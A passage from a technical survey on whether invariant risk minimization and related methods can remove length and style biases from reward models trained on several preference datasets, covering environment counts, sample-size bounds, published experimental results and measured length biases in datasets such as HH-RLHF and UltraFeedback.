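One match doesn't remove every bias. Suppose length has variance 1 in one source and 2 in another, while list use has variance 2 in the first and 1 in the second. Suppose also that the two are uncorrelated, and their average biases are the same in both sources. Their sum has variance 3 in both, so matching doesn't remove it. ISR-Cov would remove both features, because each one's variance differs between the sources. In general, up to half of the spurious directions can survive a match between two sources (author's derivation). But a combination that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, so each round shrinks the spurious part by a constant factor, and the number of rounds needed grows only as log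 d_s.

The guarantee assumes that each environment's spurious covariance includes an independent random component. Chen and colleagues prove that, even with this variation, IRM can still find a purely spurious solution when E ≤ d_s and the spurious means are linearly independent. For almost all covariances, the ellipsoids of zero-penalty predictors meet in an even number of points, so they must also meet somewhere other than the origin.

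A logarithmic requirement saves little when there are only a handful of preference sources. If two sources were enough for each halving, reducing eight biases to four and then to two would take four sources, and the last step in the proof uses three more. The total would be seven, against nine for IRM (author's calculation). The proof actually requires more than two sources per round, by logarithmic factors.

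In simulations with three invariant features, 32 spurious features and three to fifteen environments, so far fewer environments than spurious features, iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared, including pooled training and IRM. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of MNIST with a row of misleading noise added to each image. Matching without labels would not have found features that identify the digit, so they changed the method to match features at several layers of a network while training it. This worked better than matching only at the last layer.

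### Why having two classes doesn't halve the count

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends ISR-Mean to problems with k classes. For each class, ISR-Multiclass finds the directions along which the averages vary between environments, then pools them across classes. With E environments, each class contributes E − 1 directions, so the method requires (E − 1)·k ≥ d_s, or at least ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments. In simulations with five spurious features, three environments were enough for three classes, and two were enough for more than five classes.

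Preference data have two classes, "first response wins" and "second response wins", but the second class does not reduce the number of sources needed when the order of the responses is random. Eight biases then still need nine sources, not the five that two classes would seem to allow. With random order, the two class averages in source e are mirror images, m_e and −m_e. Between sources 1 and 2, the first class's average moves by m_2 − m_1 and the second's by −(m_2 − m_1), along the same line in the opposite direction. The second class therefore adds no new direction, and the requirement is still d_s + 1 (author's derivation). Wang and colleagues note that symmetric class means have this effect, and treat the symmetry as an unnecessary assumption that can be dropped. For a reward model the symmetry is unavoidable, because swapping two responses must reverse the sign of their difference.

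Graded labels might again reduce the number of sources needed. If labellers mark the winner as "slightly better" or "much better", the averages for the two grades aren't mirror images, so each could contribute its own directions. Eight biases would then need five sources (author's derivation). This works only if labellers in all sources use the grades the same way and the shifts in bias between sources aren't proportional across grades.

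### When sources pair responses differently

The methods so far all require the quality gap to have the same distribution, or at least the same average or covariance, in every source. IRM doesn't require this. Preference sources differ in how they choose the two responses, so this requirement is the methods' weakest point.

The difficulty is clearest with MRI-v1. A calibrated reward model should give wide margins when one response is clearly better and narrow margins when the two are nearly equal. If all pairs within a source had the same reward gap, the accuracies that Singhal and colleagues reported for WebGPT (61.5%) and RLCD (80%) would correspond to average margins of 0.11 and 0.83 (author's calculation). Forcing these averages to be equal would probably distort the reward for quality too.

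For ISR-Mean the damage can be almost total. Suppose one source pairs strong responses with weak ones, so that the quality gap has mean 2 and variance 4, and another pairs near-equals, with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The correct weight on quality is 1 in both. Let length have mean 1.0 in the first source and 0.9 in the second, with variance 1. The averages differ by 1.5 in quality and 0.1 in length, so ISR-Mean removes a direction that is nearly pure quality. The surviving reward is proportional to

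length − 0.07·quality.

It orders about 81% of training pairs correctly in each source, but only 13% and 18% if the length bias reverses. Quality alone would order 84% and 69% correctly, whether or not the bias reverses. ISR-Cov does no better. It discards quality and keeps length, because the variance of quality differs between the sources and the variance of length doesn't. With only these two sources, IRM would keep both length and quality. These results are all the author's calculations.

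A developer could partly check for this danger by having the same people rate the quality of sample responses from every source and comparing the gaps. If the gaps differ, a low environment count does not protect against the danger.

### Results on trained networks

ISR needs linear features, but these can come from an already trained network. Wang and colleagues took the features from the hidden layers, applied ISR to them and replaced the final linear layer. They tested this on Waterbirds (waterbirds or landbirds, with a water or land background as the misleading cue), CelebA (hair colour in photographs, with gender as the cue) and MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the cue). The table gives the lowest accuracy across combinations of label and cue, for networks that began with pooled training.

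| Dataset | Original network | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The gains are large, but they shrank to about a point or less on Waterbirds and MultiNLI when the network had already been trained to do well on its worst group. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% when only a tenth of the training examples had environment labels.

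The methods had an important advantage in these experiments because Wang and colleagues defined the environments by the misleading cue itself. All images with a water background formed one environment, and all those with a land background formed the other. The equivalent for a reward model would be to sort pairs by whether the longer response won, which requires knowing in advance that length is the problem. Preference sources differ in many ways at once, and perhaps only slightly in length bias.

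A reward model usually ends in a linear layer, so trying the same procedure on one would take little compute. It would involve computing winner-minus-loser differences in the last hidden layer, removing the directions that vary between sources, and refitting the final weights. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a reward model. Wang's group used images, text classification and tabular data, and Chen's group used Gaussian data and digits.

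### Penalising variance

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) start with a case where no number of environments is enough for IRM. The label always equals an invariant feature, and a spurious feature usually matches it. Any classifier that gives the invariant feature more weight than the spurious one makes no errors in any environment, so comparing error rates can't single out the classifier that ignores the spurious feature.

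Their remedy is an information bottleneck: among predictors with equally low error, choose the one whose output has the least entropy, that is, carries the least information. In the example, using both features carries more information than using the invariant one alone. Entropy is hard to optimise, so in practice they add the variance of the output to the loss, with a weight γ:

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·(invariance penalty in e) + γ·Var(Φ) ].

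Setting λ = 0 gives IB-ERM, which is pooled training with a bottleneck, and keeping both penalties gives IB-IRM. When the invariant features are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label, Ahuja and colleagues prove that both methods succeed without any minimum number of environments. When the invariant features are only partly informative, IB-ERM fails, and their guarantee for IB-IRM applies to regression and requires more than 2d environments, where d is the total number of features.

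Preference pairs fit the favourable case badly. If labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers, length helps predict the label even when quality is known. The theorem also requires a clear gap between the two classes in the invariant features, which rules out pairs of nearly equal quality. It allows labelling errors only at a constant rate, but labellers presumably make more errors when the responses are close in quality.

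The variance penalty is weak in this setting for a more basic reason. When responses are in random order, the variance of the output is the average squared margin. In the Gaussian model with identical sources, penalising that variance shrinks all the weights of the pooled reward by the same factor, so the reward still ranks every pair the same way and length still makes up the same share of it (author's derivation).

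Ahuja and colleagues' error rates on two synthetic classification problems show how much depends on the case:

| Invariant features | Environments | Pooled training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37% | 2% | 46% | 43% |
| Partly informative | 3 | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| Partly informative | 6 | 33% | 26% | 14% | 19% |

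The partly informative problem closely resembles the Gaussian model of preference pairs. With three environments, every method performed close to guessing, although a model trained without the spurious correlations had an error rate of only 1%. The same division appeared on Colored MNIST. On the original version, IB-ERM reached 50% accuracy and IRM reached 67%. On a version in which the digit alone determines the label, IB-ERM did better, with 72% to IRM's 61%.

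### Recovering the hidden variables

All the guarantees above are for linear models. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, allow the observed data to be a nonlinear function of the hidden variables. Their method, iCaRL, has three phases:

1. Fit a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data into a few hidden variables, and let the distribution of those variables depend on the label and the environment.
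2. Find the direct causes of the label. Two causes become more dependent on each other once the label is known, and other pairs of variables do not, so statistical tests can tell them apart.
3. Train a predictor on the direct causes alone.

Phase 1 works only if the hidden variables are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them up to reordering and a simple transformation of each. The theorem requires t + 1 combinations of label and environment, where t is the number of statistics that describe the hidden variables' distribution. Every statistic must vary independently across these combinations. Each hidden variable has at least two statistics, such as a mean and a variance, so one quality variable and three biases give t ≥ 8 and require at least nine combinations. A preference label has two values, so nine combinations require five sources. Eight biases would require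 ten sources (author's calculation). Handling nonlinearity therefore requires about as many environments as IRM's linear guarantee, or slightly more.

Lu and colleagues' theorem requires the variance of the quality gap to differ across sources, because otherwise one of the t statistics never varies (author's derivation). ISR-Cov and feature matching require the opposite. The theorem therefore needs sources that pair responses differently, which make a matching method fail.

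The synthetic evidence for iCaRL is thin. The task was to predict a variable Y from ten observed features, which a random neural network had produced from one cause and one effect of Y. The noise in the effect had a standard deviation of 0.2 and 2 in the two training environments and 100 in the test environment. The mean squared error at test was 28 for iCaRL, 150 for IRM and 221 for pooled training. But Y has variance 1, so always predicting its mean would give an error of 1 (author's calculation). When the features were a linear function of the hidden variables, iCaRL's error was 1.01, no better than that constant guess, while IRM and pooled training had an error of 0.00. Y was also continuous, so two environments supplied many combinations of label and environment, whereas two preference sources with binary labels would supply only four.

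Preference labels raise a further problem in phase 2. If length influences labellers, it is a direct cause of the label, and a method that keeps all direct causes will keep it. If its influence differs between sources, the label depends on the source even when all its causes are known, which violates the assumption behind phase 3. iCaRL could discard length only where length is merely correlated with quality and labellers ignore it.

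## How different must the environments be from one another?

The counts in the last two sections assume unlimited data, so any difference between environments is enough, however small. With finite data, a small difference can disappear in sampling error. Zhou and colleagues worked out how large the differences need to be. Their sharpest results use a linear model in which the label Y is a weighted sum of invariant features plus noise, and the spurious features in environment e are

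μ_e·Y + noise of variance 1.

The vector μ_e has one entry for each spurious feature, and only these entries change between environments. For preference pairs, they correspond to the average gaps between winner and loser in length, use of lists and tone. The main difference is that Y is continuous here rather than +1 or −1.

### The spread, and the directions it can miss

To define the spread γ, take a spurious feature j and compute its mean in each environment for given values x of the invariant features. Let Δ_j(x) be the highest of these means minus the lowest. Then

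γ = √( average over x of max_j Δ_j(x)² ).

In the model above, γ is the largest difference between any two environments in any single entry of μ_e (author's derivation). In the earlier example with sources A, B and C, the length, list and tone biases each have a range of 0.2, so γ = 0.2.

Because γ looks at one feature at a time, it can miss combinations. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the environment-difference matrix,

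Σ_{e<e′} (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ,

which sums over all pairs of environments. For any direction u of length 1, multiplying this matrix by u on both sides gives the sum of the squared differences in bias along u. The smallest eigenvalue is that sum for the direction in which the environments differ least. If it is zero, some combination of biases is equally strong everywhere.

Every difference μ_e − μ_e′ is a linear combination of the E − 1 differences from the first environment, so the matrix has rank at most E − 1. It can have full rank only if E ≥ d_s + 1, the threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM. Full rank is enough to identify the invariant features, except when terms cancel by coincidence, which has probability zero.

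The example shows how γ and the smallest eigenvalue can come apart (author's calculations). Means are in the order length, lists, tone.

| Sources | γ | Smallest eigenvalue | Direction in which the sources differ least |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0 | ⅔·length + ⅔·lists + ⅓·tone |
| A, B, C and a source with means (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | the same |
| A, B, C and D, with means (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.053 | roughly equal parts lists and tone |

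The source in the second row has a very strong length bias and no other bias. It looks unlike the first three sources and more than triples γ, but it doesn't help because its combined bias is also 1.0. Source D does expose that combination, but mostly through length. Along the least exposed direction, the bias ranges only from 0.48 to 0.62 across the four sources.

A zero eigenvalue isn't always harmful. In the earlier case where every bias is half as strong in one source as in the other, two sources are enough for IRM even though the matrix has rank one. The unexposed directions carry no bias in either source, so using them doesn't help a reward model. Zhou and colleagues likewise note that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

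The invariant directions cannot be recovered if the environments do not vary. Zhou and colleagues prove this by defining the invariance gap of a set of feature directions as the largest difference between any two environments in how the label depends on those features. The true invariant directions have a gap of zero, and a method can single them out only if no other set of the same size also has a gap of zero. When μ_e is the same in every environment, the features and label have the same joint distribution in all of them, so every set of directions has a gap of zero. More data would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of that one distribution.

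### What halving the spread costs

Between no variation and ample variation, the spread determines how much data is necessary. Let d be the number of features, k the number of invariant directions and n the number of examples per environment. Zhou and colleagues prove that there is a critical sample size

n* = C·k(d − k)/(E·γ²),

where C depends on the noise and on how correlated the features are. If n is below n*/2, every method has a large error in the worst case. If n is above 2n*, some method has an expected squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(n·E·γ²). The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue is at least a fixed fraction of γ². Without that assumption, the eigenvalue takes the place of γ² in the rate.

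Halving γ therefore quadruples the data needed. If 20,000 pairs per source were just enough at γ = 0.4, a developer would need 80,000 per source at 0.2 and 320,000 at 0.1 (author's calculation). For each halving, the developer could instead use four times as many sources of the original size, provided the differences between sources stayed as large in every direction.

The factor k(d − k) is the number of ways a k-dimensional set of directions can tilt within d dimensions. It is 24 for three quality features and eight biases, but 40,860 for ten invariant directions among 4,096 features. Using a few measured features instead of a reward model's whole last layer would cut the requirement by a factor of about 1,700, if those features capture quality and bias well enough (author's calculation).

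Even with unlimited data, the IRM penalty is weaker when the environments differ only slightly. Changing Colored MNIST's two colour error rates to 12.5% and 17.5%, which halves the gap between them, would raise the λ needed to favour shape over colour from about 19 to about 74 (author's calculation).

The problem may be intractable even with enough data. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a moderate number of samples, but any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. But the one spurious feature in these cases is easy to spot, because its covariance with the label changes between environments. Finding the predictive direction among the other features is hard, and it would be just as hard with a single environment (author's observation).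 The result therefore gives little evidence about whether length is hard to remove from a reward model.

### Experiments that varied the spread

Zhou and colleagues first tested these predictions on synthetic data, usually with four environments and 20 features, four of which were invariant. They changed one condition at a time and measured what share of the features a method selected were invariant.

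| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spread γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Samples per environment from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Choosing four of 20 features at random would give an accuracy of 0.20, so at γ = 0.1 the method did no better than chance. The first two rows don't fairly compare the effects of spread and sample size, because they start from different points and both end at the maximum. Under the theorem, a sixfold increase in γ is also equivalent to 36 times as much data, rather than ten (author's calculation).

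The image tests used Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. For Colored MNIST, γ was the difference between the training environments in how often the colour was wrong. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of test images, averaged over five runs. Group DRO trains on the loss of the worst group and requires group labels.

| Dataset and setting | Pooled training | IRM | Group DRO | IRM's lead |
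|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, γ = 0 | 54% | 61% | – | 7 points |
| Colored MNIST, γ = 0.4 | 69% | 76% | – | 7 points |
| Colored MNIST, γ = 0.8 | 76% | 84% | – | 8 points |
| CelebA, strong shared bias | 76% | 82% | 85% | 6 points |
| CelebA, no shared bias | 89% | 90% | 91% | 1 point |
| Waterbirds, strong shared bias | 68% | 74% | 79% | 6 points |
| Waterbirds, no shared bias | 84% | 86% | 87% | 2 points |

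Zhou and colleagues read these results as support for diversity, since every method did better in the more diverse setting. But pooled training ignores environments, so its gains must have another cause. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting removed the bias that the environments shared, which makes the misleading cue less useful to any method, and IRM's lead shrank. On Colored MNIST, colour is similarly almost useless in the pooled data if two environments have error rates 0.8 apart, because their average must lie between 0.4 and 0.6 (author's calculation).

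IRM's lead on Colored MNIST barely depended on γ. It was already seven points at γ = 0, where the environments should offer no signal. That lead is nearly five times its standard error (author's calculation), so chance is an unlikely explanation. In overall accuracy on the shifted test set, the lead was only 1.5 points, about twice its standard error.

One plausible explanation is that the penalty acts as a general regulariser. With identical environments and unlimited data, IRMv1 has the same optimum as pooled training, but these networks trained on only 2,000 images. The penalty can change how confident a network becomes and how quickly it fits the training set, and either could affect its use of colour. IRM may also have benefited from having an extra setting, λ, to tune. Or the environments may have differed in some way that γ didn't measure.

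Shuffling the examples between environments would help separate these explanations, because any lead that remained could not come from real differences between the environments. Without this control, the lead of seven or eight points at higher γ is weak evidence that IRM was using the spread.

The labels in this version of Colored MNIST also seem to have been much cleaner than in the original. At γ = 0.4 with 2,000 images, a greyscale model reached 93% accuracy, well above the original's ceiling of 75%. IRM reached 91% and pooled training 90%, so colour had little influence to begin with. With 500 images, the three accuracies fell to 82%, 72% and 69%, so most of the shortfall came from scarce data and affected both methods.

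### Wider differences help pooled training too

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) is mainly about the benefit to pooled training. Zheng and Teng kept Colored MNIST's original label noise and test environment and compared two pairs of training environments.

| Method | Colour wrong for 10% and 20% | Colour wrong for 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 28.3% | 49.5% |
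| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Greyscale model | 64.5% | 64.5% |

IRM did worse than pooled training with the narrow gap and better with the wide one. A second version of IRM in the same comparison scored 42.8% and 50.1%, so the ranking at the narrow gap depends on the implementation. Arjovsky and colleagues reported 66.9% for IRM with those same error rates. Tuning appears to matter at least as much as the method when the gap is this narrow.

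Zheng and Teng then widened the gap in steps from 0.10 to 0.55, and the test accuracy of pooled training rose from 28% to 56%. They attribute the rise to the larger shift between environments. But they widened the gap by raising one error rate and keeping the other at 10%, which also lowered the share of pooled images whose colour matches the label from 85% to 62.5%. Shape matches the label 75% of the time, so colour stopped being the better cue once the gap passed 0.3 (author's calculation). Their regression experiment has the same confound, because the more diverse dataset also had a noisier spurious feature.

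A cleaner test would keep the average error rate fixed. Two equally sized environments with error rates of 5% and 25% produce the same pooled data as two with 15% each, so pooled training must give the same result in both cases. Any improvement would come from IRM (author's derivation).

The accompanying theory can't establish that actual differences between environments help. Its bounds improve as α grows, but α is only an upper limit on how much any two environments differ, and identical environments satisfy that limit for every α. The bounds also require α ≤ log((E − 1)/2), where E is the number of environments, so the largest α allowed with three environments is zero (author's observations).

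### Estimating the spread from data

μ_e is unknown for real data, so Zhou and colleagues propose a diagnostic. It takes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and subtracts the lowest from the highest. This range should be near zero for a stable feature and wide for a spurious one. The median range over all features estimates the overall spread.

For a neural network, they apply the diagnostic to the last hidden layer after ordinary pooled training. The diagnostic would be misleading on a network trained with IRM, because successful training suppresses the features that vary. In one IRM run, the median fell from 0.040 at epoch 5 to 0.011 at epoch 29 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. If the median is small, they recommend collecting more varied environments. If the median is adequate but n is below the estimated n*, they recommend more samples or fewer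 features.

On pooled-training features, the median rose from 0.12 to 0.45 between the low- and high-diversity settings of Colored MNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 on CelebA, and from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. But the 0.12 comes from the setting where γ = 0, and with two environments of 1,000 images each, sampling error alone would produce a median of only about 0.03 (author's calculation). Either the environments were smaller or more numerous than that, or they differed in some unintended way, which might also help explain IRM's lead in that setting. The diagnostic needs a baseline, which could be measured by shuffling examples between environments.

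The diagnostic has three further weaknesses (author's calculations):

- It examines features singly. In sources A, B and C, the ranges are 0.08 for length, 0.14 for lists and 0.18 for tone, but zero for the combination that misleads the reward model.
- The median describes the typical feature. If most features are stable, it stays near zero even when a few spurious ones vary widely.
- A correlation also depends on how much a feature varies. In the earlier example of one source that pairs strong responses with weak ones and another that pairs near-equals, the correct weight on quality is the same in both, but its correlation range is 0.26. Length has a range of 0.04, so the diagnostic would mistake quality for the spurious feature.

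Checking the individual ranges alongside the environment-difference matrix would reduce the first two problems. The third requires a separate measure of how wide the quality gaps are in each source.

### How many samples each environment needs

Separate theoretical work addresses how much data ordinary training needs to work in new environments. Its results concern pooled training or a close variant of it, so they don't show when an invariance penalty starts to work.

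Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, gives a minimum number N of samples per environment for pooled training:

N ≥ 2M²·log(1/δ)/(ε²E) + κ·d_vc/(ε·m).

Here ε is the tolerated excess loss, M the largest possible loss, δ the chance of failure, d_vc the VC dimension of the model class (a measure of its flexibility), and m a measure of how clear-cut the labels are. The factor κ varies only slowly with N. The first term shrinks as environments are added, but the second doesn't, so each environment needs some minimum amount of data no matter how many environments there are.

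With Zheng's illustrative constants and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 357 samples per environment for three environments, 280 for four and 59 for a hundred. The figure never falls below 50, however many environments there are. Zheng's constants set κ·d_vc to 1. A value of 1,000, still modest for a neural network, would raise the minimum to 50,000, and the number of environments would then barely affect how many samples each one needs (author's calculation).

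The formula is best treated as a rule of thumb because its proof contains an error. One step assumes that a single classifier fitted to the pooled data has an average training loss no higher than that of classifiers fitted separately to each environment, but its loss is in fact no lower (author's observation). The step holds only if one classifier fits every environment best, which rules out the conflicts between environments that invariant learning relies on. Zheng's bound on test error also includes a term for the distance between the training and test distributions, and no amount of training data reduces that term.

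Zheng builds on two earlier results about the number of environments. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) argue that models perform poorly in new environments because they were trained on too few environments, even when each supplies plenty of data. They found that test accuracy on DomainBed, a standard benchmark, rose steadily with the number of training environments.

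In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that environments are drawn at random from some family and ask how many a learner must see to do reasonably well on nearly all the rest. The answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, D, which is the size of the largest set of environments such that, for every subset, some model in the class has low error on that subset and high error on the others. After E environments, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments on which the learner fails is at most of order (D·log²E + log(1/δ))/E. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound.

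The paper's learner minimises the worst error across environments rather than the average. The paper shows why pooling can fail with a choice between two classifiers. One has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while the other has no error in half of the environments and 0.5 in the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

With four environments and 95% confidence, the term log(1/δ)/E is 0.75 before including the unknown constant and the term with D (author's calculation). The guarantee is therefore almost uninformative for three or four preference sources.

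Dwork and colleagues find that similar environments make the task easier, with D equal to 1 if all are alike, whereas Zhou and colleagues find that similarity makes it harder. The results are compatible because the aims differ. A reward model that relies on length will do well on new sources with the same length bias, so similarity helps if the model will be used only on such sources. Invariant learning is meant for settings where the bias changes, and similar training sources provide no evidence that it will.

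### IRM and pooled training on the same amount of data

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods. It distinguishes cases where the label depends on the full set of features in the same way in every environment from cases where it doesn't.

Under covariate shift, the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same across environments, and only the mix of inputs changes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and empirical risk minimization (ERM) then approach the same predictor, and for large model classes they need almost the same amount of data. With a million candidate models and a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the data needed is about 4% higher for IRM than for ERM, provided the tolerance on IRM's penalty isn't very strict (author's calculation).

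In the second case, some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, and their relation to the label changes between environments. Pooled training then stays biased even with infinite data. For linear models with squared loss, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within √ε of the invariant predictor, where ε is the slack allowed in the penalty, once the sample size reaches

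16·L′⁴·log(2H/δ)/ε².

L′ bounds the derivative that the penalty squares, and H is the number of candidate models. Halving the distance to the invariant predictor requires dividing ε by four, which multiplies the data needed by 16. Under the rate Zhou's group derived, the same improvement takes four times the data (author's calculation). The factor of 16 is an upper bound, so IRM may need less data in practice.

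The guarantee also assumes that the environments differ widely. For each candidate predictor, Ahuja and colleagues collect the loss gradients from all environments in a matrix and require the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix times its transpose to exceed a fixed threshold. This eigenvalue plays the same role as the smallest eigenvalue of the environment-difference matrix. The condition can hold only if there are at least as many environments as features, and for polynomial models of degree p, the number of environments must grow as the number of features to the power p.

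Their experiments used four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In one, they produced covariate shift by selecting images more often when the colour matched the label, and IRM and pooled training performed about equally. In the other three, colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. IRM did better in all three, and pooled training still did poorly with more data. But when colour and label shared only a hidden cause, IRM had an error rate of 45%, barely better than guessing, compared with 70% for pooled training.

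Preference sources could fall into either case. If labellers in every source give length the same weight relative to quality, the data show covariate shift. Both methods then learn to reward length, and adding more pairs only brings their results closer together.

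## What length and style biases do the available preference datasets share?

Labellers in most public preference datasets favour longer and more heavily formatted responses. Because the direction of the length bias rarely changes, an invariance penalty on length would have to rely mainly on differences in its strength. Labellers' preferences about refusals, informality and practical advice vary more between datasets, and some reverse. Many datasets share prompts, responses, judges or whole blocks of pairs, so they supply fewer distinct environments than there are datasets.

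### The main datasets

*What's In My Human Feedback?* describes a preference dataset as a combination of three distributions: prompts, response pairs for each prompt, and labels for each pair. Two datasets can differ in any of the three. The table shows where the responses and labels in ten public datasets came from, and how length relates to the label.

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the responses | Who or what chose between them | Preferred response |
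|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,350 pairs | Language models | Annotators | 2.9 words longer on average; longer in 58% of pairs in one split |
| SHP | 385,000 pairs | Reddit users | Reddit votes | – |
| WebGPT comparisons | 19,578 pairs | A language model | Annotators | Longer slightly more often |
| Stack | 100,000 pairs used | Stack Exchange users | Upvotes | Longer slightly more often |
| RLCD | – | A language model with contrasting prompts | The prompt | Longer slightly more often |
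| UltraFeedback | 64,000 prompts, four responses each | Four language models per prompt | GPT-4 | Longer on average |
| Chatbot Arena | 55,000 pairs | Over 70 language models | Users | Longer on average |
| AlpacaEval | 805 prompts, 258 models | The 258 models, each against GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Longer on average |
| PRISM | – | 21 language models | Annotators | – |
| Community Alignment | – | One language model, asked for four answers with diverse values | Annotators | – |

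HH-RLHF is a collection of dialogues from Anthropic, whose annotators compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. SHP stands for Stanford Human Preferences. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a website where users compare the answers of two models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark whose results take the form of preference pairs. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values.

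Some datasets contain less independent evidence than their sizes suggest. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists 349,000 pairs but only 39,000 prompts in SHP's training split, so each prompt supplies about nine pairs on average. AlpacaEval yields about 208,000 comparisons, all on the same 805 prompts and against the same GPT-4 answers (author's calculations).

### How much longer are the preferred responses?

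Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, made the broadest comparison of length. They examined 14 preference datasets from Hugging Face and found that preferred responses were generally longer than rejected ones, though they show this in a chart without stating the figures. HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, Nectar and Skywork, four other well-known preference datasets, have no separate entry among the 14.

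Hu and colleagues read the chart as a sign that human labellers favour length, but humans didn't label every dataset on the list. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a reward model labelled a set of answers from a small language model. In a listed variant of HH-RLHF, GPT-4's answers replace the preferred responses, so any length gap there partly reflects how GPT-4 writes.

In the original HH-RLHF, preferred texts are only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found averages of 956 and 940 characters, a gap of 16 characters or 2.87 words. Their sample data show that each text contains the whole conversation, which is identical within a pair up to the last reply. This shared text doesn't affect the gap, but it inflates both averages, so the replies themselves differ by more than the 1.7% that the averages imply (author's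 observation).

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preferred response is the longer one in 58% of pairs in rm-static, a split of HH-RLHF. This is compatible with a small average length gap. If the replies in every pair differed by 18 words and the longer one was preferred 58% of the time, the average gap would be (0.58 − 0.42) × 18 = 2.9 words (author's calculation). A few pairs in which a much shorter reply was preferred could also offset many in which a slightly longer one was. Alternatively, the rm-static split may differ from the full dataset.

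Reward models trained on HH-RLHF tend to score longer responses higher. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports rank correlations between reward and length of 0.18, 0.26 and 0.39 for three reward models, each trained from a different language model. Since the correlation varies this much between models trained on similar data, it is a poor measure of the bias in the data.

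Datasets about images show a wider range of length biases. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied three datasets whose responses describe a picture or answer questions about it. They treated each dataset as an environment and assumed that some representation predicts the label consistently in all three. The last column gives the accuracy of a text-only reward model on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

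| Dataset | Longer-preferred rate | Accuracy without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 67.8% | 85.5% |
| VLFeedback | 59.8% | 85.4% |
| POVID | 31.5% | 99.5% |

POVID reverses the usual direction, probably because it creates rejected responses by inserting false details into correct answers, which tends to add text. The low rate is therefore not evidence that anyone preferred shorter responses. Invariant learning needs a contrasting environment, but POVID may not be a suitable one, because its quality gaps consist of inserted errors and may have little in common with the gaps in other datasets.

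These datasets also contain cues other than length. Always picking the shorter response in POVID would be right at most 68.5% of the time (author's calculation), well below 99.5%. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that longer and shorter responses won equally often, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. The cues these models learned did not carry over between datasets. Even reward models that saw the pictures averaged only 68.1% on the other two datasets, compared with 91.4% on the dataset they were trained on, and in one case a model trained on POVID did worse than chance.

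### Why the rates are hard to compare

The longer-preferred rate depends partly on how long the responses are. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's prompts in five length ranges. GPT-4 then judged each answer against a reference answer it had written without a length limit; these reference answers averaged 364 words.

| Average length of answer | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|
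| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

Extra length helped up to about 700 words and hurt after that. Zhao and colleagues found a similar curve in reward models trained on HH-RLHF data. Rewards rose steadily with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly among the longest. The same labeller could therefore prefer the longer answer at a high rate in a dataset of short answers and at a rate near or below 50% in a dataset of very long ones. A difference in rates between two datasets doesn't prove that their labellers weigh length differently (author's inference).

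Some of the preference for length is also reasonable, because longer answers usually contain more information. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times in a row, its win rate fell below 50%, so GPT-4 was not rewarding word count alone. If the longer answer is preferred 58% of the time, that rate combines a bias that a developer wants to remove with a preference for fuller answers that the developer may want to keep, and the rate alone can't separate the two.

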